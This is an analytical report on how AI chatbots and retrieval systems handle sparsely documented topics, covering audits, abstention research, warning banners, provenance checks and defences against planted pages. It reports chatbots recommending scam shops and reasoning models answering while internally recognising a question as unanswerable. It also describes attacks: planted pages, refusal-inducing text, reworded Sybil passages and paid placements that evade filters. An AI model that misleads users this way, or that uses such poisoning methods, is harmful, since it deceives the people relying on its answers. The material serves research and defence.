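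Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published fact-checks of them. Using the same claims each time avoids the problem of comparing different ones. The material included AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the fact-checks.

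One good page is therefore not always enough, though fact-checks may still help a great deal on average. A system may not have found the new page, or may have found it among many pages that repeated the claim. Between the two rounds of questions, other outlets may also have published corrections, or the false claim may have spread further.

Chatbots' answers can improve over a longer period, as they did for two of NewsGuard's Pravda claims. In early 2025, four of ten chatbots told NewsGuard that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and six accepted the claim about the Truth Social ban. In an informal retest published that November by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. By then the claims had become well-known examples of AI misinformation. The companies had also updated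 their chatbots, so better sources may not fully explain the improvement.

### Fake shops and dead retailers

Fraudsters can profit from a single wrong answer, and the topics that suit them are often small. In a November 2026 study by the company Podqi, testers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real retailers, posed as closed ones or sold knockoffs.

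Of the chatbot answers that included a risky shopping site, 57 per cent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 per cent listed it without comment and only 9 per cent warned the shopper away. The chatbots did better with foreign propaganda, possibly because reporters and fact-checkers write about false claims in the news, but hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a particular shop is fake.

Smaller brands appeared to be the worst affected. This fits the idea that honest pages protect an answer, because a large brand like Birkenstock has many more genuine retailers online. But a brand's size is only a rough guide to how many pages cover it. Fraudsters may also prefer small brands because those firms are slower to get fake shops removed. Small brands would then have more planted pages as well as fewer honest ones.

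Questions about regional websites also led to risky sites more often than some others. Asking about a particular region can create a void around even a famous brand. If a company has no Finnish shop, no legitimate page will offer one, so a fake site with a Finnish address may be the closest match to the question. A retailer that has closed leaves a similar gap because shoppers keep searching for its name after the real site is gone. Landymore notes that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found ChatGPT recommending clones of defunct brands' websites that were designed to steal banking details.

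Scammers who publish fake customer-support contacts, a fraud known since September 2026 as "Dark Sourcery", could exploit the same kind of gap. When a firm handles complaints only through its app, no genuine page lists a phone number, so nothing contradicts an invented one.

Podqi's figures measure how often shoppers might meet risky sites, but not how often anyone tried to steer a chatbot. Many of the sites may have been built to catch people using ordinary search engines, since fake shops existed long before AI search. Podqi is also a business, and its choice of brands and definition of a risky site could affect the rates. The study is more useful for comparing the three chatbots, because they answered questions about the same brands.

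### Language, wording and timing

Comparisons between languages look like a natural experiment on scarcity, because the same claim may be covered by many accurate pages in one language and few in another. In the NewsGuard audit *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false pro-China claims, five targeting Taiwan and five targeting the West. The table shows how often the chatbots gave false information in response to neutral and leading questions.

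| Target of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The target mattered more than the language. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little of Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to dominate the sources. That could explain the English results, but it fits the Mandarin results less well, because Taiwan has a large Mandarin-language press and the chatbots still did worst when asked about Taiwan in Mandarin. The difference may come from Chinese state media publishing far more false material about Taiwan than about the West, rather than from a lack of accurate reporting. Each group also had only five claims, so one unusually successful falsehood could shift the result considerably.

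Chatbots are sometimes more likely to repeat false claims in English than in another language. When the French newspaper *Les Echos* tested Mistral's chatbot on false claims about France, President Emmanuel Macron and his wife, the chatbot repeated them 58 per cent of the time in English and 31 per cent in French, according to Euronews (2025). French reporters presumably cover French rumours more fully than others do. Sadeghi describes tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially prone to citing Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. These results all fit the idea that local coverage makes chatbots harder to mislead, but models also tend to perform less well in languages with little training text, so a weak answer in Gaelic may reflect a shortage of good pages, a weaker grasp of the language or both.

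Chatbots can sometimes make up for a gap in one language with a source in another. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised debunkings of conspiracy theories for him that existed only in Turkish. A count of English pages would have missed those sources and made the topics look undocumented.

The effect of a question's wording is harder to separate from the effect of scarcity, because obscure claims need specific questions. An auditor can ask about biological weapons in general terms, but a question about 13 laboratories in Armenia has to include the number and the place, and those details lead the search towards the pages where the false claim originated. Auditors would need to ask equally detailed questions about well-covered events to separate the two effects.

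Audit results also depend on when the audit is done. In NewsGuard's yearly comparison, as reported by The Decoder, the leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18 per cent of responses in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Meanwhile, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero as they gained web search. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent, a much smaller increase. These figures could have changed even if honest coverage had not become scarcer.

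Auditors also need to know that a claim is false before they can score the answers, so they usually start from claims that a fact-checker has already debunked. NewsGuard had fact-checked every claim in the NPR test, and some were more than six months old when the team asked about them. Such a sample leaves out rumours in their first hours and products like Ulvexa that no fact-checker has heard of yet.

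## Declining to answer and warning the reader

When no reporter or fact-checker has written about a product like Ulvexa, an AI system can still decline to answer (researchers call this abstention) or answer with a warning. NewsGuard's yearly comparison showed that chatbots decline much less often now that they can search the web.

### A threshold for answering

An abstention rule compares a score with a threshold. The system gives an answer a score, *s*, for how well the evidence supports it. If *s* is at least *τ*, the system answers, and otherwise it declines. *SURE-RAG* (2026), a proposal for checking evidence in RAG systems, defines coverage as the share of questions that pass:

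coverage(*τ*) = number of questions with *s* ≥ *τ* ÷ total number of questions.

A higher threshold lowers coverage. It also makes the remaining answers more accurate, provided that the score has something to do with the truth.

How confident a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The system should therefore be more than 50 per cent sure before answering if *L* is 1, and more than 90 per cent sure if *L* is 9.

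*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't. The table gives the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores.

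| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

With Gemini, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. It removed more wrong answers than correct ones for all four models, presumably because a guess is more likely than a remembered fact to change from one attempt to the next.

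### Why models guess about rare facts

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to produce text like the text it reads. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. For a birthday missing from the training data, there are 364 wrong dates to choose from and one right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the model's error rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least roughly

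number of facts that appear exactly once ÷ number of training examples.

If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the data, one should expect the model to invent at least 20 per cent of birthdays. This expectation rests on a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. When many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all.

Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the data. Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries and town meeting notes as examples of facts that may appear only once, and these make up much of a village's history.

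The proof applies to a model that has only been through this first stage. Developers then train it further, partly to stop it from making things up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the guessing that remains. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

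OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, got more than three-quarters of the questions in one test wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. The two-answer check would also seem to make models worse to a developer who compares them by accuracy, since all four models gave fewer correct answers with it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. When they did so, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

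### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine. Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made practically no difference.

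Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by an average of 24 per cent in the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with their non-reasoning counterparts. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models showed internal signs of recognising unsolvable problems but answered them anyway. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, helped somewhat.

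Those models are now old, and some newer ones decline far more readily. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering partially. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, now scores 54, although the set of questions has changed.

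The trade-off remains. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most answers right, 68 per cent, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22 per cent were wrong. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. Together with its 4 per cent rate, this means Argon got at most about 48 per cent right and left roughly half the questions without a full answer.

Models also differ widely in how often they make up answers about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could reply "NA". They did so 66 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano made up an answer for 0.5 per cent of the names, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B for 92 per cent. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat non-existent concepts much like rare ones, so these results probably apply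 to sparsely documented topics too.

A model that correctly says it has never heard of Ulvexa may still answer once a search has given it a page to read.

### A planted page passes the test

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without retrieval and 52 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 19 per cent. Part of the drop is welcome, since documents often contain the answer. But when they didn't, the models still gave many wrong answers.

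Telling a model to decline does not reliably prevent unsupported answers. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 fairly small models with instructions to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 per cent of the 300 questions they should have declined. They also refused up to 29.7 per cent of another 300 that the documents did answer.

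A separate check on the documents may work better. Joren and colleagues call a set of documents sufficient for a question if the information in them supports a plausible answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example, agreed with human judges about sufficiency in 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases. Models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, by luck or from prior knowledge, so refusing all of those questions would have lost many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency test with the model's own confidence and had the model answer only when the combined score passed a threshold. The share of correct answers among the questions answered rose by 2 to 10 per cent.

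Such a test should stop some bad answers on sparsely documented topics. *SURE-RAG* counts documents as insufficient if they name the right subject but lack the fact in question. The weather and property listings for Harrold-Oklaunion, for example, name the place but not its founder.

The test does not protect against the seller of Ulvexa. A page stating that the supplement is safe for children counts as sufficient because it contains a plausible answer to the parent's question. Joren and colleagues wanted to know whether a model had enough information to answer. They deliberately allow the answer in the documents to be false, because a system in use has no answer key to compare it with.

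An honest page can even do worse than a planted one. If a doctor writes that nobody has tested Ulvexa on children and its safety is unknown, a strict judge may call the evidence inconclusive and therefore insufficient. The two-answer check probably wouldn't help either, since a model is likely to give the same answer both times if it reads the same page.

Both *SURE-RAG* and Joren and colleagues treat documents as insufficient when they contradict each other and don't resolve the conflict, so one accurate page contradicting the seller's claim could make the system decline to answer. But a data void lacks such a page.

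### How often a warning appears

In the live-web trial with one planted page per topic, Guerra and colleagues checked whether the chatbots hedged when they cited or used the page. They counted any nearby expression of doubt, such as "unverified" or "not yet confirmed". Only 40 of 149 answers, or 26.8 per cent, contained one. The table breaks down these 40 answers by chatbot and by the tone of the question.

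| Chatbot | Neutral | Excited | Sceptical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1 of 18 | 4 of 21 | 5 of 17 | 10 of 56 |
| ChatGPT | 3 of 14 | 5 of 18 | 7 of 13 | 15 of 45 |
| Sonar Pro | 4 of 18 | 5 of 16 | 6 of 14 | 15 of 48 |
| All | 8 of 50 | 14 of 55 | 18 of 44 | 40 of 149 |

Sceptical wording raised the odds of a warning to 2.59 times the average, and neutral wording lowered them to 0.42 times. Someone who asks what a thing is, with no reason to doubt it, is therefore the least likely to get a warning. Even sceptical questions got a warning less than half the time.

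The trial has no figures for how often the chatbots hedge when they rely on honest pages. If they hedge just as often when a topic's only source is a careful local historian, the warning doesn't help the reader decide which page to trust.

### Google's warning banners

Google has tried labelling data voids in ordinary search. One banner appeared when Google found no good match for the query, another warned that the results "may not have reliable information on this topic", and a third marked results that were changing quickly. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, looked for all three by running 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. They took the queries from social media posts that urged people to search for something, a common way of steering people into a data void.

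About 1 per cent of the queries produced a banner, almost always the one for poor matches. The warning about unreliable results appeared for 301 queries (0.021 per cent) in the first round, for 0.015 per cent in the second, and for none in the third. The average quality of the websites returned had hardly changed by then, and many of the queries that used to trigger the warning still led to poor sites. Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google discontinued the warning.

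While it lasted, the warning appeared inconsistently. When the researchers repeated the 301 queries roughly every four hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2 per cent of those with a warning had lost it by the next round, even though the search results were often very similar. Queries restricted to a single website never triggered the warning, even if the site was notorious for false health claims.

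The researchers also trained a model to recognise results pages that resembled those with the warning. It classified 0.44 to 1.16 per cent of all results pages as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had labelled. This is a rough estimate because the model learned from Google's choices, but a simple cut-off based on website quality gave a similar range.

The more common banner has the same weakness as a sufficiency test. It depends on how well the results match the query, and a page written about Ulvexa matches a search for Ulvexa perfectly, so the first planted page would probably make the banner disappear.

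Readers seem to take some notice of warnings. Robertson and colleagues summarise earlier research in which labels on social media posts reduced belief in misinformation, and warnings in search generally helped people judge biased or poor results. They also cite evidence that warning people about sources of unknown reputation may slightly lower their trust in accurate ones, which would disadvantage a reliable village historian with a new website. These studies looked at posts and lists of links, and readers may more easily miss a hedge partway through a fluent AI answer.

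### A thousand questions with one source each

Suppose people ask an AI system 1,000 questions, and the web has exactly one page on each. Attackers planted false answers on 5 per cent of the pages, and the others are correct. A system that repeats what it reads gives 950 correct answers and 50 false ones. If it refuses to answer from a single source, it answers none of the questions, so it loses the 950 correct answers to avoid the 50 false ones.

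That is 19 correct answers lost for every false one avoided. In the test of the two-answer check, Gemini 3 Pro lost about one correct answer for every two false ones avoided. The check works because disagreement between two attempts is a fairly good sign of a guess, whereas having only one source is a poor sign of a planted page when most single sources are genuine.

By the threshold formula, refusing makes sense only if a false answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A false answer about a museum's opening hours clearly doesn't, but one about a supplement that a parent is about to give a child may well do. The threshold of 19 assumes that attackers planted 5 per cent of the pages. That figure is invented, and the threshold falls quickly as it rises. If attackers had planted half of the pages, refusing would make sense as soon as a false answer did more harm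 than a correct one did good.

The system could instead answer and add a label such as "one source, published last week". All 950 correct answers would still reach readers. If the label led them to reject 60 per cent of the false answers and 10 per cent of the correct ones, they would avoid 30 false answers and lose 95 correct ones, or about three correct answers lost for each false one avoided. But if the label made them distrust all answers equally and reject 40 per cent of both, they would avoid 20 false answers and lose 380 correct ones, which is 19 to one, the same ratio as refusing.

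A label is therefore useful only if it helps readers tell good pages from bad ones. "Published last week" is suspicious for a page about a medieval church but normal for one about a product released on Monday. "The only source is the company that sells it" would help the Ulvexa parent more, though the system would have to find out who published the page. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help, since it appears under every answer.

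A label also leaves the decision to the person who knows what is at stake. The system can't distinguish a parent about to give Ulvexa to a child from a student writing about advertising. Because the label depends on the search results instead of the wording of the question, people who ask neutrally would see it as often as sceptics do.

### Attackers who want a refusal

Attackers may also want a system to decline to answer. Security researchers have shown in laboratory tests that planted text can make a RAG system refuse a question it would otherwise have answered, which they regard as a form of denial of service. For instance, a manufacturer might want chatbots to decline questions about a safety complaint.

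If a system follows a crude rule of declining to answer whenever any page contradicts the others, an attacker could block an answer with a single planted page that the system reads, whether the topic has three genuine pages or 30. The extra genuine pages would help only by keeping the planted page out of the results.

Weighing the two sides is safer. In the cost model, suppose that all pages count equally, the language model has no prior knowledge, and the system declines to answer unless one side leads by at least three pages. An attacker now needs 28 planted pages to block an answer that 30 honest pages support. For the local business with three honest pages, one planted page still blocks the answer, but getting the system to state the false claim takes six planted pages instead of four. The rule makes false answers harder to produce, but refusals are still easy to provoke on sparsely documented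 topics.

Many attackers gain little from a refusal. The seller of Ulvexa, for example, earns nothing when a chatbot declines to discuss it. But a refusal does help the manufacturer that wants to hide a complaint. A system can avoid this by reporting the disagreement, as Perplexity did when sources differed on the shape of a frog's snout. The reader would then see both the complaint and the manufacturer's denial, unless planted pages had pushed the complaint out of the results.

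## Checking provenance, counting independent sources and adding good ones

An AI system needs to know each page's provenance (who published it, when and where) to warn the parent that Ulvexa's seller is the only source. It can also apply a source threshold, stating a claim only if a minimum number of independent sources support it. Both checks sort pages that already exist, so if none of them is honest, somebody has to write an honest one.

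### What a page's origin can establish

A page usually names its publisher and gives a date, but the site's owner can make up both. Domain records are harder to fake. WHOIS, a public lookup service for domains, shows when a domain was registered and sometimes who owns it, although many owners use a privacy service to hide their names. If a site claims to have covered a village since 1998 but its domain is a month old, it cannot have done so at that domain. An old registration date is weaker evidence because domains change hands, as in Google's example of a casino page on a former elementary school's website.

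Signed content credentials tie a file to its publisher more firmly. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and uses a secret key to sign it along with a statement of who made the file and how. A reader's software recomputes the hash, which will differ if anyone has altered the file, and checks the signature against a certificate that links the key to the publisher. A valid credential shows that the holder of a certain key vouched for exactly this file. Readers can infer very little from a missing credential, because most honest publishers don't sign their pages and anyone can strip a credential from a copy.

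Provenance checks don't establish whether the content is true. The seller of Ulvexa could sign its page under its real name, on a domain it has owned for years, and still be wrong about children. The checks are better at exposing impersonation. Mochizuki and Noguchi point to the Doppelganger operation, which created more than 700 fake news sites that copied the look of real media. The address of such a site can reveal that it is fake even when the layout doesn't. But a retired teacher's new website on the history of Harrold-Oklaunion would do no better in these checks than a hoaxer's, because both are new, unsigned and by someone nobody has heard of.

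### How hard it is to publish on a cited site

Mochizuki and Noguchi used provenance to estimate how hard it would be for an outsider to place text on the sites that AI services cite. In May 2026, they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about American and Japanese political parties and collected 3,861 answers. Two AI search models categorised the cited publishers using each page's address and domain record, and the researchers resolved any disagreements between the models. Open platforms and self-owned sites counted as low-barrier, news organisations and companies as medium-barrier, and universities and governments as high-barrier. The party's own website was a separate category.

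GPT-5 took 67 per cent of its citations on American parties and 83 per cent of those on Japanese parties from the party's own site. It took almost none from low-barrier sites, while Gemini took 13 per cent for American parties and 17 per cent for Japanese ones, so a planted blog post would probably have had a better chance with Gemini. Claude took 59 and 37 per cent, respectively, from medium-barrier sites.

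The party in power looked more exposed by this measure. Only 10 per cent of GPT-5's citations about the Republican Party led to the party's own site, compared with 87 per cent for the American opposition parties. Mochizuki and Noguchi suggest that the volume of writing about governing parties may displace their official pages. If so, abundant coverage can replace the one source an outsider can't easily alter. But they also report that the services often cited the Green Party of the United States's own site, even though the party had more than two billion Google hits. Its name is made of two common words, which probably inflates that count. For Claude and Gemini, most citations about the Republicans went to medium-barrier sources such as news organisations, which may well be better evidence about a party than its own website.

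Every question concerned a national party, so the study did not test sparsely documented topics. On those, the high-barrier category may simply be empty.

### Trusted sites where anyone can post

A rating for a whole site is of little use when its users write the pages. In the citation map by Liu and colleagues, Google's AI search and Grok cited Reddit more than any other site. Baidu's chatbot, Wenxin, gave 20 per cent of its citations to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. The researchers tried out 22 publishing platforms behind often-cited sites, and 18 of them reviewed posts within minutes or showed no delay. A new Baijiahao account could publish 15 articles a day.

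Some platforms did restrict new users. Toutiao required a certification that takes at least 1,000 followers, NetEase required proof of identity and took a week to approve an account, and Reddit restricted users without a record of well-received contributions. Such rules make planting a page harder, but the platforms set them for their own purposes, and an AI service has no control over them.

Choi and colleagues created a LinkedIn profile and a Wikipedia entry for a fictional person, Vyrelin Drosamir, and ChatGPT and Perplexity used this material in their answers. A system that counted reputable domains would have found two sources for Drosamir's existence, even though the same researchers wrote both.

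An AI service could rate the account that wrote a post instead of the site, based on the account's age and earlier posts. The vendor that sold 13 posts for $14 could get around this check because it used accounts with a history. The platform can see more, such as whether several accounts share a phone number, but it may have little reason to pass this on to the AI service.

### Letting each passage vote

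Checking provenance also does not settle what a system should do when pages of similar standing disagree. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, the first method with a mathematical guarantee against planted passages, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*.

An ordinary RAG system gives the language model all the retrieved passages at once. RobustRAG, in its basic form, gives it one passage at a time, and the model answers from that passage alone or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. The system then extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops the rare keywords and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest, without showing it the passages again. A planted passage affects only one of the answers, so it adds at most one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats its claim. It also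 can't change how the model reads the other passages, as Hu worried it might.

The guarantee is easiest to derive for multiple-choice questions, where the system simply takes a vote. Suppose that *n* honest passages lead to the right answer and *m* planted ones reach the model. In the worst case, all the planted passages support the same wrong answer, so the right one is certain to win only if

*n* > *m*.

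This is the cost model again, with equal weights and no prior knowledge. Passages that produce "I don't know" have no vote, so weather data for Harrold-Oklaunion adds nothing to *n*. If the system has room for only *n* passages, each planted one also pushes out an honest one. The vote is then *n* − *m* against *m*, and the condition becomes

*n* > 2*m*.

The table shows how many planted passages the vote can withstand.

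| Honest passages before the attack | If there is room for every passage | If each planted passage pushes out an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one honest and one planted passage, the vote is tied, and no rule that uses only the text can break the tie safely. The two pages would read the same whichever one was planted, so any rule that picks the honest page in one case would pick the planted page in the other. The system needs information from outside the text, such as provenance or prior knowledge. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and note that even a human could not answer accurately from such passages alone.

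Open questions require even more honest passages. In the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the usable answers, or in at least three answers if that is fewer. With ten usable answers, a keyword has to appear twice, so a lone planted claim is dropped. With five or fewer, one appearance is enough, and the planted claim reaches the final step alongside the true one.

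The researchers tested the method on ten Google Search passages per question, one of them corrupted. It guaranteed the right answer to about 70 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent of short-answer questions, whatever the corrupted passage contained. With five of the ten corrupted, the guarantee disappeared. Xiang and colleagues focused on a single corrupted passage because they trusted the search engine to keep out most others. That trust is reasonable for news quiz questions, but not for a search for Ulvexa, because the seller wrote every page.

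A newer method, *RAGSentinel* (2026), discards passages that a second language model represents very differently from the rest, but its guarantee also assumes an honest majority. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) tries to avoid this assumption by using each passage's search rank or reliability score, which helps only if honest pages have the better scores. In tests for *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026), attacks on RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG succeeded 23 per cent of the time with one planted passage, 52 per cent with two and 59 per cent with three.

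### One actor posing as many

A vote among sources is meaningful only if different people are behind them. When one actor poses as many, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. John Douceur, who introduced the term in 2002, argued that a system can practically never rule out such attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. The web has no such authority. The posts about PedoSAT, the imaging technique that Liu and colleagues invented, appeared on 13 pages across five websites, but a single buyer was behind them all. A threshold of three sources would let the claim through if the system counted pages or websites, but not if it counted buyers.

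Checking who owns the sources is the most direct test of whether they are independent. Shared registration details or advertising accounts can link websites that look separate, but this doesn't work for posts on other companies' platforms. Timing is weaker evidence. Thirteen posts about an imaging technique within 28 minutes look suspicious, but thirteen newsrooms may well report an earthquake that quickly, some of them using the same agency story.

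Copied text is easy to detect, but attackers can easily avoid copying by rewording. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) built groups of six passages that support the same false answer in different words, enough to fill most of the top ten retrieved results. Filters that look for near-identical wording caught plain copies, but reworded passages could evade them. Comparing meaning caught the remaining passages, but it also produced nine times as many false alarms on legitimate passages about the same topic.

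Honest sources often resemble one another for good reasons, so a test that rejects similar sources can exclude honest ones and admit fakes. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes hospitals that jointly train a medical model. One defence ignored participants whose contributions were suspiciously alike, and it withstood identical fake hospitals even when they made up 60 per cent of the group. Once each fake added its own random noise, the fakes looked less alike than the real hospitals, whose data shared genuine patterns. The proposed remedy is to check identities before anyone can join, which the open web does not do.

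On a sparsely documented topic, a similarity test may remove the only honest source. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* examined a detector that flags tight clusters of similar passages. In a test without any attack, the detector made some answers worse. In 80 per cent of those cases, a single source supplied all the evidence, and its passages had formed a cluster.

Requiring a minimum number of separate sites raises the attacker's costs. In the cost model's example, each placement that the system reads costs $62.50, so a three-site minimum brings the total to $187.50. But the same rule also stops the system from answering on any topic with only one or two honest sources.

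### Wikipedia's threshold

Wikipedia has used a source threshold for about two decades. Under its general notability guideline, a subject normally qualifies for an article if reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth. A seller's own pages don't count, however many there are. Editors usually expect more than one independent source and generally count several pieces from the same organisation as one.

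Hoaxes have passed anyway. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war in 17th-century Goa, lasted from 2007 to 2012 and held a quality award for most of that time, although it cited books that did not exist. Another article credited a Scot named Alan MacMasters with inventing the electric toaster. It began as a student joke in 2012, and newspapers and books repeated the story before a teenager exposed it in 2022. Anyone counting sources would have found several that seemed independent but went back to the same article.

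Kumar, West and Leskovec studied Wikipedia hoaxes in *Disinformation on the Web* (2016). Editors caught most hoax articles quickly, but a few survived for a long time and attracted many links from other websites. Readers who saw a hoax next to a genuine article identified the hoax only about two times in three.

Notability also applies to whole articles, not to each statement in them. Stoner did not have to show that his 6 Nimmt! championship was notable, because he added it to an existing article about the game. A single statement normally needs only one reliable source.

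The threshold also keeps out deserving subjects. In 2018, a volunteer reviewer turned down a draft article on the physicist Donna Strickland for lack of suitable sources, and Wikipedia still had no article on her when she won the Nobel Prize that October. Knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth is even harder to include. A 2011 project recorded people in India and South Africa describing local customs and proposed citing the recordings, because little or nothing about the customs existed in print. Accepting such evidence would help village historians, but hoaxers could also record false accounts and cite them.

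### Filters in the laboratory

Other defences try to detect planted text or limit its effect on the model. Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared seven of them on the same questions. The table gives their results on Natural Questions with five CorruptRAG texts per question. Each cell gives the percentage of planted answers, then the percentage of correct answers.

| Defence | Original collection | Five honest texts added |
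|---|---|---|
| None | 88 / 4 | 50 / 36 |
| Paraphrasing the question | 83 / 4 | 42 / 36 |
| Perplexity filter | 89 / 4 | 47 / 37 |
| Norm filter | 89 / 4 | 47 / 37 |
| AstuteRAG | 69 / 23 | 31 / 70 |
| InstructRAG | 62 / 37 | 29 / 71 |
| RobustRAG | 26 / 46 | 8 / 72 |
| TrustRAG | 4 / 70 | 5 / 71 |

The two detection filters, one for unnatural wording and one for unusually large values in the vectors that represent a text, had almost no effect. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the collection, which makes it hard to find a cut-off that separates planted texts from ordinary ones. The choice of language model mattered more than either filter, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attacks markedly better than the other models they tested.

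AstuteRAG and InstructRAG, which have the model use its own knowledge as well as the retrieved texts, helped somewhat. TrustRAG, which removes suspicious clusters of text and then has the model answer from its own knowledge and any remaining texts, nearly eliminated the attack, but it answered only about 70 per cent of these questions correctly while under attack. With neither an attack nor a defence, the system answered 82 per cent correctly from the original collection and 98 per cent from the enlarged one. TrustRAG's filter often discarded all five texts even when none was malicious.

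These results probably don't carry over to Ulvexa, even though the original collection had few honest texts. When TrustRAG discards every text, the model answers from what it learned in training. That can help with these questions, which came from ordinary Google searches about facts in Wikipedia, but not with questions about Ulvexa if the model has never heard of it. Knowledge from training may also explain why RobustRAG did fairly well even when planted texts outnumbered honest ones, since its last step shows the model only keywords.

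Choi and colleagues trained a re-ranker, a program that reorders the retrieved documents before the model reads them. Each training example contained a question, a relevant document, an irrelevant one and a poisoned version of the relevant one. Training penalised the re-ranker for scoring either the irrelevant or the poisoned document above the relevant one. Without this defence, their attack lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by nearly 21 per cent with the most vulnerable retriever and by 2 to 4 per cent with the others. On Natural Questions, the losses ranged from 2 to about 10 per cent. The researchers report that the re-ranker consistently reduced the damage, but it was trained on the same kind of poisoned text used in the tests. Every training example also included a genuine document that the re-ranker could move up, and the researchers did not test it on topics without one.

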